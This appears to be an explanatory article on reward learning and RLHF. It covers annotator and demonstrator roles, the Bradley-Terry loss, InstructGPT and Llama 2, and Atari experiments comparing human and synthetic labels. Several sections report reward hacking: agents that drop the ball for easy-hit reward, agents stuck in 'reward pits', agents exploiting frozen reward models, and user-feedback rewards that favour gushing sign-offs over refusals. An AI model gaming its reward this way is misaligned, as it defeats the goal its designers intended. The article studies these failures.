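# Experts, annotators and the quality of learned reward models

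## Demonstrations, preference labels and the reward model

Reward learning trains a computer system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and changes to get more reward in future. The reward usually comes from a programmer or a game's score. In reward learning, people instead supply examples and judgements, and a second program, the reward model, learns from them to produce the reward. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots and video games, and developers of language models use it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

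Training pushes the system towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the result depends heavily on the people the reward model learns from. Some of them demonstrate the task, and others judge which of two attempts is better. One person can do both, but the two groups are often different people, who may differ in skill, in knowledge of the task, or in what they want from it.

### Goals that designers cannot write down

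*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would write such a function. A designer could try a simple approximation, but the robot would often learn to score well on it without making the eggs the designer wanted. The target reward, which is the scoring the designers mean the system to learn, exists only in their heads.

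People can often perform a task, such as making scrambled eggs, while a machine records them. The recording is called a demonstration. Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations directly, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Both methods need someone who can do the task, and Christiano and colleagues pointed to robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which people find hard to steer through a demonstration. A system that only imitates also cannot go far beyond the person it copies.

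Judging a behaviour takes less skill than demonstrating it. Someone who could never do a backflip can usually tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips because in some domains they found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would be too expensive. So people judge a small sample, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements and then scores the rest. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

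Comparisons also have weaknesses. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that they provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. They also noted that an agent exploring at random may produce only similar clips, which give a person little to compare. They combined comparisons with demonstrations because a few demonstrations can start the agent off somewhere more interesting.

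### The expert, the annotator and the training loop

Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents to play Atari games without access to the score. In their method, an expert provides demonstrations, and an annotator, "possibly the same as the expert", gives preference feedback. The reward model estimates a reward from the annotator's preferences and, in some versions, from the demonstrations. The policy, which chooses the agent's actions, learns from both the demonstrations and the reward model.

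These definitions depend on what a person does, regardless of how well they do it. The expert's three recorded games of Pong, for example, averaged a score of −8. "Expert" is also commonly used for a specialist whose judgement a field takes as its standard, such as a physician who checks other people's labels on medical answers but may never have given a demonstration.

The loop runs as follows.

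1. The expert plays the game, and the researchers record it.
2. The policy trains on the recordings alone for 20,000 batches. The main pressure at this stage is to value the expert's action above every other action by a fixed margin.
3. The policy plays. The researchers cut clips of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds each, at random from the result and arrange them in pairs, 500 pairs on the fullest schedule.
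4. The annotator watches each pair and marks one clip as better, or both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers discard the incomparable pairs and store the rest as preference labels. In some runs they also paired each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and had the computer mark the demonstration as better, which yielded 1,000 further labels without troubling the annotator.
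5. The reward model trains on the stored labels for 50,000 batches. The policy then goes through the demonstrations a second time, because part of its training objective needs a reward for every step and only now is there a reward model to provide one.
6. The policy plays for 100,000 steps and learns from the reward model's scores. The researchers draw new clips from this play, the annotator labels them, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches on all the labels collected so far. This step repeats 500 times.

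A full run used 6,800 labels over 50 million agent steps, with more labels early in the run than late. In most runs, a program with access to the true game score provided the labels instead of a human annotator. When people did the labelling, they worked roughly every six hours, or about once every twelve iterations.

Repeated labelling matters because the policy keeps changing and reaching situations that no earlier clip covered. If it has found a way to score well on the reward model while playing badly, that behaviour appears in the next clips, and the annotator can rate it lower. The expert can't make such corrections because their work ends before the loop begins, although their recordings stay in the policy's training data until the end.

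### From labels to scores

A preference label records only which clip was better. To get from there to a score, Ibarz and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues before them, used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the reward model's outputs over every step of a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

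$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to turn the gap between two players' points into the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same amount to both clips' rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward model's raw score for a single clip has no meaning by itself.

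Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big( m \log p + (1 - m) \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs, $p$ is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip of the pair, and $m$ is the label: 1 if the annotator preferred the first clip, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

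For example, if the reward model's outputs add up to 3 over the first clip in a pair and 1 over the second, the difference is 2, and the predicted chance that the annotator picks the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the annotator picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is −log 0.12, about 2.13, which is about seventeen times as much. If the annotator calls it a tie, the loss is 1.13.

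The loss also determines how strongly each label changes the gap between the two scores. When the first clip scores 2 higher, a label for it widens the gap with a gradient of 0.12, and a label for the second clip narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.88. If 88 labels favour the first clip and 12 favour the second, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 2. If 60% of the labels favoured the first clip, the gap would settle at 0.4; at 99% it would settle at 4.6. With unanimous labels it would keep growing, which is one reason for adding a penalty on large scores. These figures are for a pair considered alone; in a real network, thousands of pairs share the same parameters, so training on one pair also affects the scores of others. The size of a learned reward difference therefore reflects how consistently the labels favoured one clip, which the formula treats as a measure of how much better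 that clip is.

Both teams modified the formula to allow for annotator error. People sometimes err even when the right answer is obvious, but the plain formula gives such errors almost no probability once the gap is large. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which replaces $\hat{P}$ with $0.9\hat{P} + 0.05$ and caps predictions at 95%. On a pair with a gap of 10, a single contrary label then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so one mistake does much less damage.

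### The same method for language models

For a language model, a prompt replaces the game situation and a written answer replaces the clip. The reward model takes the prompt and the whole answer and outputs a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents the sequence of steps OpenAI used as the typical one.

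Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others submitted by OpenAI's customers.

Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the company's models had produced. Ranking saves time because four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model was a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learned from the pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the pairs for each prompt. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as if they were independent. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch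 prevented the overfitting.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, needs no further labels. The language model answers prompts from a third set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the language model towards higher scores in small steps. A penalty grows as the language model moves further from its supervised version, because the reward model's scores are less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

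A team of about 40 contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings. The feedback loop between annotators and policy was looser than in the Atari work. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third steps can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons were between answers from the supervised models. Annotators therefore saw relatively little of what the later policies wrote and had fewer chances to correct it.

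Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals, with a simpler related method, direct preference optimisation, gaining ground. In this method, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They expressed the reward through the language model's own probabilities and trained the model directly on the comparisons. The method still uses preference labels and the Bradley-Terry formula, so any faults in the labels still affect the finished model.

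### One annotator behind every label

Neither the formula nor the loss includes a variable for who gave a label. Liu and colleagues point out that everyone who uses the standard formula therefore assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe the assumed source of the labels as "one canonical human teacher with fixed noise properties". They observe that developers of language models, including Ouyang and colleagues, made this assumption but found that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

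Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Developers pool the labels anonymously and fit one reward to them. Some developers first merge several annotators' judgements of the same answer, for instance by majority vote, before training the reward model, a step included in Coyne's outline of the process. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists further premises: that each annotator has a preference at all, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

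The assumption is that annotators are equally careful as well as alike in taste. The 10% allowance for random answers is the same for an annotator who replays every clip and one who is distracted. Some later methods multiply the reward difference by a separate reliability, β, for each annotator, whereas the standard formula in effect sets β to 1 for everyone.

In the earlier pair, 88 of 100 labels favored the first clip, and the reward model learns a difference of 2 whatever produced that split. A hundred equally careful people might all have preferred the first clip, with occasional slips at the rate the formula predicts. Or 76 people might have chosen it without hesitation while the other 24 guessed, with half the guesses landing on it. Or nobody might have slipped or guessed, and 12 people wanted something different from the game. If the designers had known who the 24 guessers were and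 thrown out their labels, the difference would have been much larger. If the 12 dissenters meant what they chose, a score that puts the first clip ahead is wrong for them, and collecting another thousand labels from the same mix of people would not change that.

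## Why the demonstrator and the annotator are often different people

Annotators are usually easier to find than experts because judging play takes less skill than demonstrating it. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, used Atari demonstrations that an expert game tester had recorded for an earlier project, but their annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The researchers told the contractors to judge only the outcome they could see in each clip.

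### Getting past the demonstrator

In Pong, the tester never finished ahead in three recorded games, so imitation alone could produce only a weak player. Preference labels don't impose this limit, because the policy generates the attempts and the annotator only has to choose between them.

Suppose the quality of a policy's attempts follows a bell curve. Keeping the better of every two attempts raises the average quality by 0.56 standard deviations. An annotator who picks the better attempt only three times in four, however large the gap between the two, still achieves half that gain. The gain is the same whether or not the annotator could have produced either attempt. Training moves the policy towards the kept attempts, so the next round of comparisons starts from a higher average. The gains stop once the policy is so good that the annotator can no longer pick the better attempt more often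 than chance.

Touvron and colleagues (2023) made a similar case for language models in *Llama 2*, after training Meta's openly released chat model. They observed that even proficient people vary a great deal in how well they write, so a model that imitates them learns their worst answers along with their best, and can write no better than the most skilled of them. They thought people were more consistent when comparing two answers, and that the reward model quickly learned to give the worst answers low scores. They compared this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

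However, they did not measure writing and judging in the same people. Their most direct evidence came from 180 examples in which they compared handwritten answers with answers from a model they had trained on such writing. The model's answers were often just as good, which was a reason to stop paying for more writing but doesn't show how well the writers could judge.

### A few recordings and thousands of labels

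The tester recorded between three and nine episodes for each Atari game. At 15 agent steps per second, the episodes total about 12 minutes of play for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q*bert. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that an annotator gives 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds, so the full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours per game.

The researchers could also reuse the same recordings in every experiment, whereas each run with human annotators needed new labels throughout. At one session every six hours, a full run needs about 40 sessions over ten days. A pool of contractors can cover that schedule more easily than one specialist.

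Having some demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but adding more would not have helped much. Half of the recordings worked about as well as all of them, and 20%, usually a single episode, already made a significant difference. Even a small amount of an expert's time was therefore valuable.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

The best-known early language-model projects, InstructGPT (2022) and Llama 2 (2023), each had one workforce do both jobs. These examples are dated, but both projects published unusually full accounts of their staffing.

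OpenAI tested writing and judging separately when it chose its contractors. Candidates ranked answers from a model, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted people who did well at both, with rough thresholds of 75% agreement on the rankings and an average score of 6 for the writing.

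The contractors nevertheless worked with different information in each role. The team had written about 89% of the prompts in the demonstration data, but customers had written 80% of the prompts in the ranking data, so contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted much more often when ranking. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could guess wrong.

The rankings also produced far more data, between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs compared with roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The contractors did less writing than even that smaller number suggests, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers recombined into several training items. In the items built from contractors' prompts, half of the demonstrations were no longer than 18 tokens, or about a dozen words.

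Meta hired people through outside vendors. For a demonstration, the worker wrote both the prompt and the answer. For a comparison, the worker wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was. Meta's annotators knew the intent behind each prompt because they had written it themselves, unlike OpenAI's contractors. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers from a newer version of the policy.

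Touvron and colleagues recall that many on the project initially preferred demonstrations, which give a denser signal because a written answer gives the model a target for every word, while a comparison yields a single choice. They changed their minds partly because reinforcement learning proved cheaper and faster. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and then collected 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for each demonstration.

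### Who does each job in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators still do both jobs, ranking pairs of replies by how engaging they are and rewriting poor ones. In a separate exercise, an annotator gently challenges a character to see whether it will contradict its own description. If both replies do, the annotator writes one that fits. These rewrites are demonstrations, but Meta asks for them where the model has just failed.

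Models now do some of the demonstrator's remaining work. In rejection sampling, which Meta also used for these characters, developers draw several answers from a model, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and train on them as if a person had written them. The annotators' preferences then determine both which examples the policy imitates and what reward it receives.

Some companies also collect judgements from users. OpenAI, for example, occasionally shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, while hired annotators are expensive and may not know the topic. But users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and the usual checks don't work on them, because a company cannot insert questions with known answers into someone's private conversation or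 ask that person to label the same pair again.

Users may also be reacting to something other than the quality of an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict hearts, and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that learned from hired annotators. With the largest weight on hearts, the new policy received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness scores fell. Heavy optimisation for hearts could also lead a model to sign off repeatedly with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused.

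Nie and colleagues kept hired annotators' comparisons as their main source of reward. They found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and ended up using only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user kept chatting, to help select training examples.

Other language models now supply labels on a scale that no human workforce could match. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. People labelled a small set under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, until the collection reached about a million. The tens of millions of pairs added after that involved no new human labels. People mainly guided the labelling models and provided a test set for the reward model.

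For mathematics and programming, developers can sometimes do without annotators, because a program can check the answer against a known solution or run the code through tests.

### When judging is as hard as doing

In the Atari racing game Enduro, annotators could recognise good driving without being able to drive that well themselves. Points build up faster the faster the car goes, and crashes hold the score back. A viewer can see within two seconds which car is faster or has crashed. The contractors' labels produced a reward model that tracked the true score well, especially over longer stretches of play. The tester's games averaged only 641 points, and the trained agents beat the tester in every condition.

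Judging an answer to a legal question can take the same work as answering the question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs built from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. In one illustrative pair, about which Act introduced cyberstalking offences, one answer names the Crimes (Stalking) Act 2003 and the other names the Crimes Amendment Act 2001. Both are single, fluent sentences, and nothing in the wording reveals which is wrong. An annotator who doesn't know has to look it up.

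Some pairs are harder still because none of the ten passages the model receives contains the answer, and the right response is to say so. An annotator who skims the passages may prefer a confident reply that the accused got five years in prison. Only someone who has read all ten can be sure that none supports it.

Franzone and colleagues note that unsupported legal conclusions can look highly convincing. Language models did all the labelling in their study, so it doesn't measure how often human annotators would be fooled. Still, the examples show that Meta's comparison with art doesn't fully apply to law, because people can judge a painting by looking at it but can't tell a false legal citation from a true one that way.

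Reference material can make such judgements easier. In the legal dataset, the labelling model checked each answer against one supplied with the question. In the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code. With this help, an annotator can know less than an expert, but each label takes far longer than comparing two video clips, and someone qualified may have to write the reference answer first. Separating the roles therefore saves less in specialist fields, where experts' time tends to cost the most.

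### One person in both roles

Demonstrations and labels can disagree even when the same person provides both, because demonstrations show what that person can do and labels show what they approve of. The Pong tester lost points steadily but, if asked to compare clips, would presumably have preferred the ones in which the player scored. The tester's Breakout recordings never showed a good way to score, which is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind the wall. The automatic labels favoured demonstration clips over the agent's, on the assumption that whatever the expert did was worth approving, and they made the agent play worse in Breakout.

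The InstructGPT reward model allowed for the same gap. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore meant that the reward model, trained on the contractors' rankings, rated an answer above their average demonstration.

Instructions can also make one person apply different standards to different tasks. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Meta's annotators rank replies by how engaging they are but follow written guidelines when rewriting them. The same annotator could prefer the livelier of two replies and then write something more restrained without being inconsistent.

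## An experiment that separated the two roles: learning Atari games

Atari games come with a score, so researchers can hide it from an agent during training and use it afterwards to grade the agent. Ibarz and colleagues used this to test how much the results depend on the annotator. For each game they kept the expert game tester's recordings and changed who supplied the preference labels. The contractors labelled in some runs, and a synthetic annotator, a program that reads the score, labelled in others.

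### Nine games and two kinds of annotator

Six of the nine games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) had already appeared in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents have great trouble exploring them without demonstrations. They blacked out the score on the screen and withheld the signals that normally mark a lost life or the end of a game, so the agent could learn the goal only from the recordings and the labels.

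The synthetic annotator added up the points in each clip and preferred the higher total, or called a tie. Contractors judged the same kind of clip by eye. Under the 2017 instructions, they were to play the game for five minutes first, then pick the clip "in which better things happen", regardless of what level the agent had reached or how many lives it had left. Ibarz and colleagues took their rule about judging only visible events from these instructions.

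There were four labelling schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Contractors worked only on the two largest.

With synthetic labels, combining labels and demonstrations beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. Demonstrations helped most in the three added games and in Q*bert, where 1,133 labels with demonstrations beat 6,800 without them. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent trained on labels alone made no progress. Enduro was the exception, where demonstrations held the agent back because the tester who recorded them drove poorly.

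The table below gives average scores. The learned-reward column comes from runs with 6,800 synthetic labels plus automatic labels that favoured the demonstrations. The last column compares contractors with the synthetic annotator in runs without the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true score | Human labels compared with synthetic |
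|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Similar |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Clearly worse |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Similar |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Similar |
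| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Similar |

Contractors did better than the program only in Beamrider, probably because they rewarded useful steps on the way to scoring. In Pong, the agent needed only a few synthetic labels to play well, but with contractors' labels it still improved significantly between 3,400 and 6,800 labels. The expert's skill doesn't explain the three bad results. The tester was superb at Montezuma's Revenge and weak at Pong, and both kinds of annotator worked with the same recordings.

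### What the contractors rewarded

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer collects keys and treasure among deadly traps. Contractors marked down clips in which the explorer died, but the game takes no points away for a death. The agent became passive, which helped it avoid death but not find treasure. The contractors may have been following instructions. The 2017 instruction sheet listed any visible death as "definitely bad", although that study did not include Montezuma's Revenge. If the later contractors worked from the same rule, the designers' instructions conflicted with the designers' own measure of success.

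In Pong and Breakout, contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent then sometimes learned to drop the ball, because play restarts with an easy hit. Doing so increases its total reward whenever the learned reward for a hit is larger than the learned penalty for a lost ball. For Breakout, the 2017 instruction sheet had listed hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks and keeping the ball in play. For Pong, it listed getting the ball past the opponent as good and letting it through as bad, so the wording can't fully explain the contractors' priorities in that game. The short clips may have contributed, since a clip can show a hit without showing whether it led to a point.

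Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had thought this might help in the games that are hard to explore, but it created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. This may happen because the reward model's input is only the last four frames, so it can't distinguish an agent's first walk towards a door from its fiftieth. Suppose walking towards the door gives a reward of 1 and walking back gives 0. An agent that paces back and forth gets 1 per lap forever, and going through the door would end that reward. If walking back gave −1, the rewards from pacing would cancel out, but annotators who can only mark one clip as better have no direct way to specify that.

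Reward shaping means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. It worked well in the 2017 study. Contractors favoured any progress towards passing cars in Enduro, and the agent trained on their preferences outperformed one trained on the true score. They also followed instructions to prefer a simulated four-legged robot standing upright, which helped it learn to move. But the 2017 Enduro agent scored nothing when trained on synthetic labels, which left a problem that shaping could solve. Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, which reached 1,600 points from synthetic labels without demonstrations, and contractors' labels brought no clear advantage.

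Annotators can shape rewards in ways that a reward model cannot represent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites earlier findings that people who reward an agent directly often adjust the reward to the agent's current behavior. They might praise a clumsy attempt early in training and ignore the same attempt later. A model that scores only what is on the screen must give both attempts the same reward.

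### Four causes of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a poor result:

1. The reward model fails to fit its labels.
2. The agent fails to earn the reward that the model offers.
3. The annotator mislabels clips.
4. The annotator's idea of good play differs from the game's score.

The synthetic annotator makes it possible to study the first two alone, because it judges only by the score and reads it correctly. To check the fit, the researchers compared the reward model's loss with the lowest loss it could have reached. The loss on a tie is at least log 2, or 0.69, however good the model is, so in a game where 60% of pairs are ties, the minimum average loss is 0.42. The loss stayed fairly close to the minimum in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent drove well. Enduro awards points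 continuously, so the annotator picked a winner even when two clips were nearly identical. The reward model missed many of those tiny differences but learned to recognise crashes.

The researchers also plotted the learned reward against the true score, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With a perfect reward model, every point would fall on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the points came reasonably close to a line in most games, particularly over the longer stretches, and the researchers concluded that poor fit was not the main problem. The results were similar for contractors' labels in Q*bert. Over 25 steps, the reward model did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but over 1,000 steps the learned reward tracked the score well.

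Even perfectly accurate labels don't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the labels didn't show how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than shooting enemies. The researchers' penalty for ending a game was also too small to outweigh the extra shooting time from staying underwater, and a more careful annotator would not have fixed either problem.

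Some failures are due to the agent. Even when it trained on the true score of Montezuma's Revenge, it reached only 4,640 points, against the expert's 33,220, so better labelling could not be expected to close most of that gap. The true-score column gives only a rough upper limit, however, because the labels cover so little of the agent's play.

The remaining causes of the gap between human and synthetic labels are mislabelling and differences of aim. To separate them, the researchers made the synthetic annotator mislabel clips at various rates. Errors at the 5% to 10% rate they had observed among the contractors had little effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Random error therefore explains part of the failure in that game, alongside the penalty for deaths. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors' preference for hitting the ball explains the gap better than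 random error does.

Montezuma's Revenge is probably so sensitive to wrong labels because it awards points so rarely. Suppose one pair in 50 contains any points. Then only 136 of 6,800 labels would carry information about scoring. An annotator who got 7.5% of all labels wrong would mislabel about 500 pairs in which nothing was scored and the right answer was a tie. The reward model would have to learn from roughly 126 correct preferences mixed with about 500 false ones.

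If the researchers arrived at the 5% to 10% error rate by comparing labels with the game's score, a contractor who deliberately marked down a death would count as mistaken. Scattered errors also do less harm than the same number concentrated on one kind of event, so tests with random errors may understate the damage from human errors. The rate isn't unusually high. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a small study of expert users, most of whom already knew RLHF. Their labels contradicted the task's true reward in 12.8% of cases when they compared ordinary pairs, and in 10.8% when they used an interface that showed many behaviours at once.

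### Reward models that stop learning

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained an agent from scratch on it for 50 million steps. This should be easier than the original task, since the reward model is already good when the agent starts. Using the frozen model did not help significantly in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

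One weakness agents could exploit was imprecise timing in the reward model. Each label covers a whole clip, so the model can place the reward slightly before or after the event that earned it and still predict the label correctly. An agent may then be able to collect the reward without completing the event.

Continued labelling normally corrects such tricks. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when labelling had stopped. Scores also dipped temporarily in other runs, especially when labels were noisy. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Pong when they collected labels only at the start. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and their rallies went on endlessly.

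These failures can occur even with good labels. The frozen reward models came from the best of several runs, so their labels were almost certainly synthetic. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in simpler settings, using only synthetic labels. In one setting, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of labels the same. Longer training produced a better first agent but a reward model that was worse at training new ones. With the longest training, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. They suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

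In a second task, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The first agent seldom visited the other room, so the labels hardly covered it. Some reward models wrongly gave high scores there, so several new agents did much worse than the first. Averaging five reward models removed the failures, because their mistakes differ from model to model. McKinney and colleagues caution that both tasks were simple and that the same remedies may not work on larger ones.

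Some reward functions do pass the test. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies performed nearly optimally on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when a policy trained for much longer than the repair process had lasted. Whether a reward model is good enough therefore depends partly on how long policies will train on it.

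### One human run and a questionable standard

The Atari experiments provide less evidence about contractors than about synthetic labels. Each experiment with synthetic labels ran three times, but the comparison of reward models had only one human-labelled run per game. Breakout scores vary widely from run to run, depending on whether the agent learns to tunnel behind the wall, so bad luck could account for some of the contractors' poor result there. The reward-model plots also favour the synthetic annotator, because they show its most successful run, in which the reward model also learned from the automatic labels.

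Crowdsourced labels did much better in *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which compared them with synthetic labels on five Atari games, using 2,000 pairs per game and three runs each. Crowdsourced labels led to an average score of 33.5 in Breakout, against 3.0 for synthetic ones, and 18.6 against 18.5 in Pong. Both results contradict the earlier finding. The agents in *Uni-RLHF* learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded play, so they couldn't try out new behaviour, such as dropping the ball on purpose, and learn from the reward it earned. That might explain why human labels did no harm, but not why synthetic labels did so badly in Breakout.

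The game score is also a questionable target reward. A contractor who wants the explorer to survive has not misunderstood Montezuma's Revenge, and the label counts as an error only because the researchers graded by points. Similar disagreements occur in robotics. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, each shown with its true reward above it. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Designers who use reward learning because they have no formula for the goal might well agree with the volunteers.

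The agents are also old. In November 2018, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) presented a method that solved the game, in which the learned-reward agent had scored only 3,000 points. An agent that explores better would depend less on annotators' hints about where to go, though it might also find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The choice of algorithm changes the results even among agents of the same period. Without demonstrations, and with somewhat different numbers of synthetic labels, the 2017 agent scored about 10,000 in Beamrider and the 2018 agent about 3,000, while in Enduro the 2018 agent scored far higher.

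### Fifty people for every pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference six years later, was a larger comparison of human and synthetic labels. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. The study involved 2,033 people from 46 countries. Fifty of them judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. The synthetic annotator preferred whichever clip earned more total reward under the task's hand-written reward function. Labelling took place in ten rounds over the first 190,000 training steps, and each policy then trained to 500,000 steps without further labels. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

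They divided each policy's score by that of a policy trained on the true reward, so a ratio of 1 means the two scored equally well. The table gives these ratios after one round of labelling and for the period after the last round. It also gives the share of first-round pairs that the crowd and the program labelled the same way.

| Task | Same label, first round | After first round: human / synthetic | After last round: human / synthetic |
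|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The two sources agreed least on running, yet their policies performed almost equally well after the first round. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that close agreement between human and synthetic labels isn't necessary for similar performance. One reason is that many disagreements were mild. The crowd often called a tie, but the program never did, so every tie counted as a mismatch. A tie trains the reward model to give both clips similar scores, which is much less harmful than preferring the wrong clip. The researchers think these ties helped the crowd early on, when the walker was flailing at random and neither clip was better.

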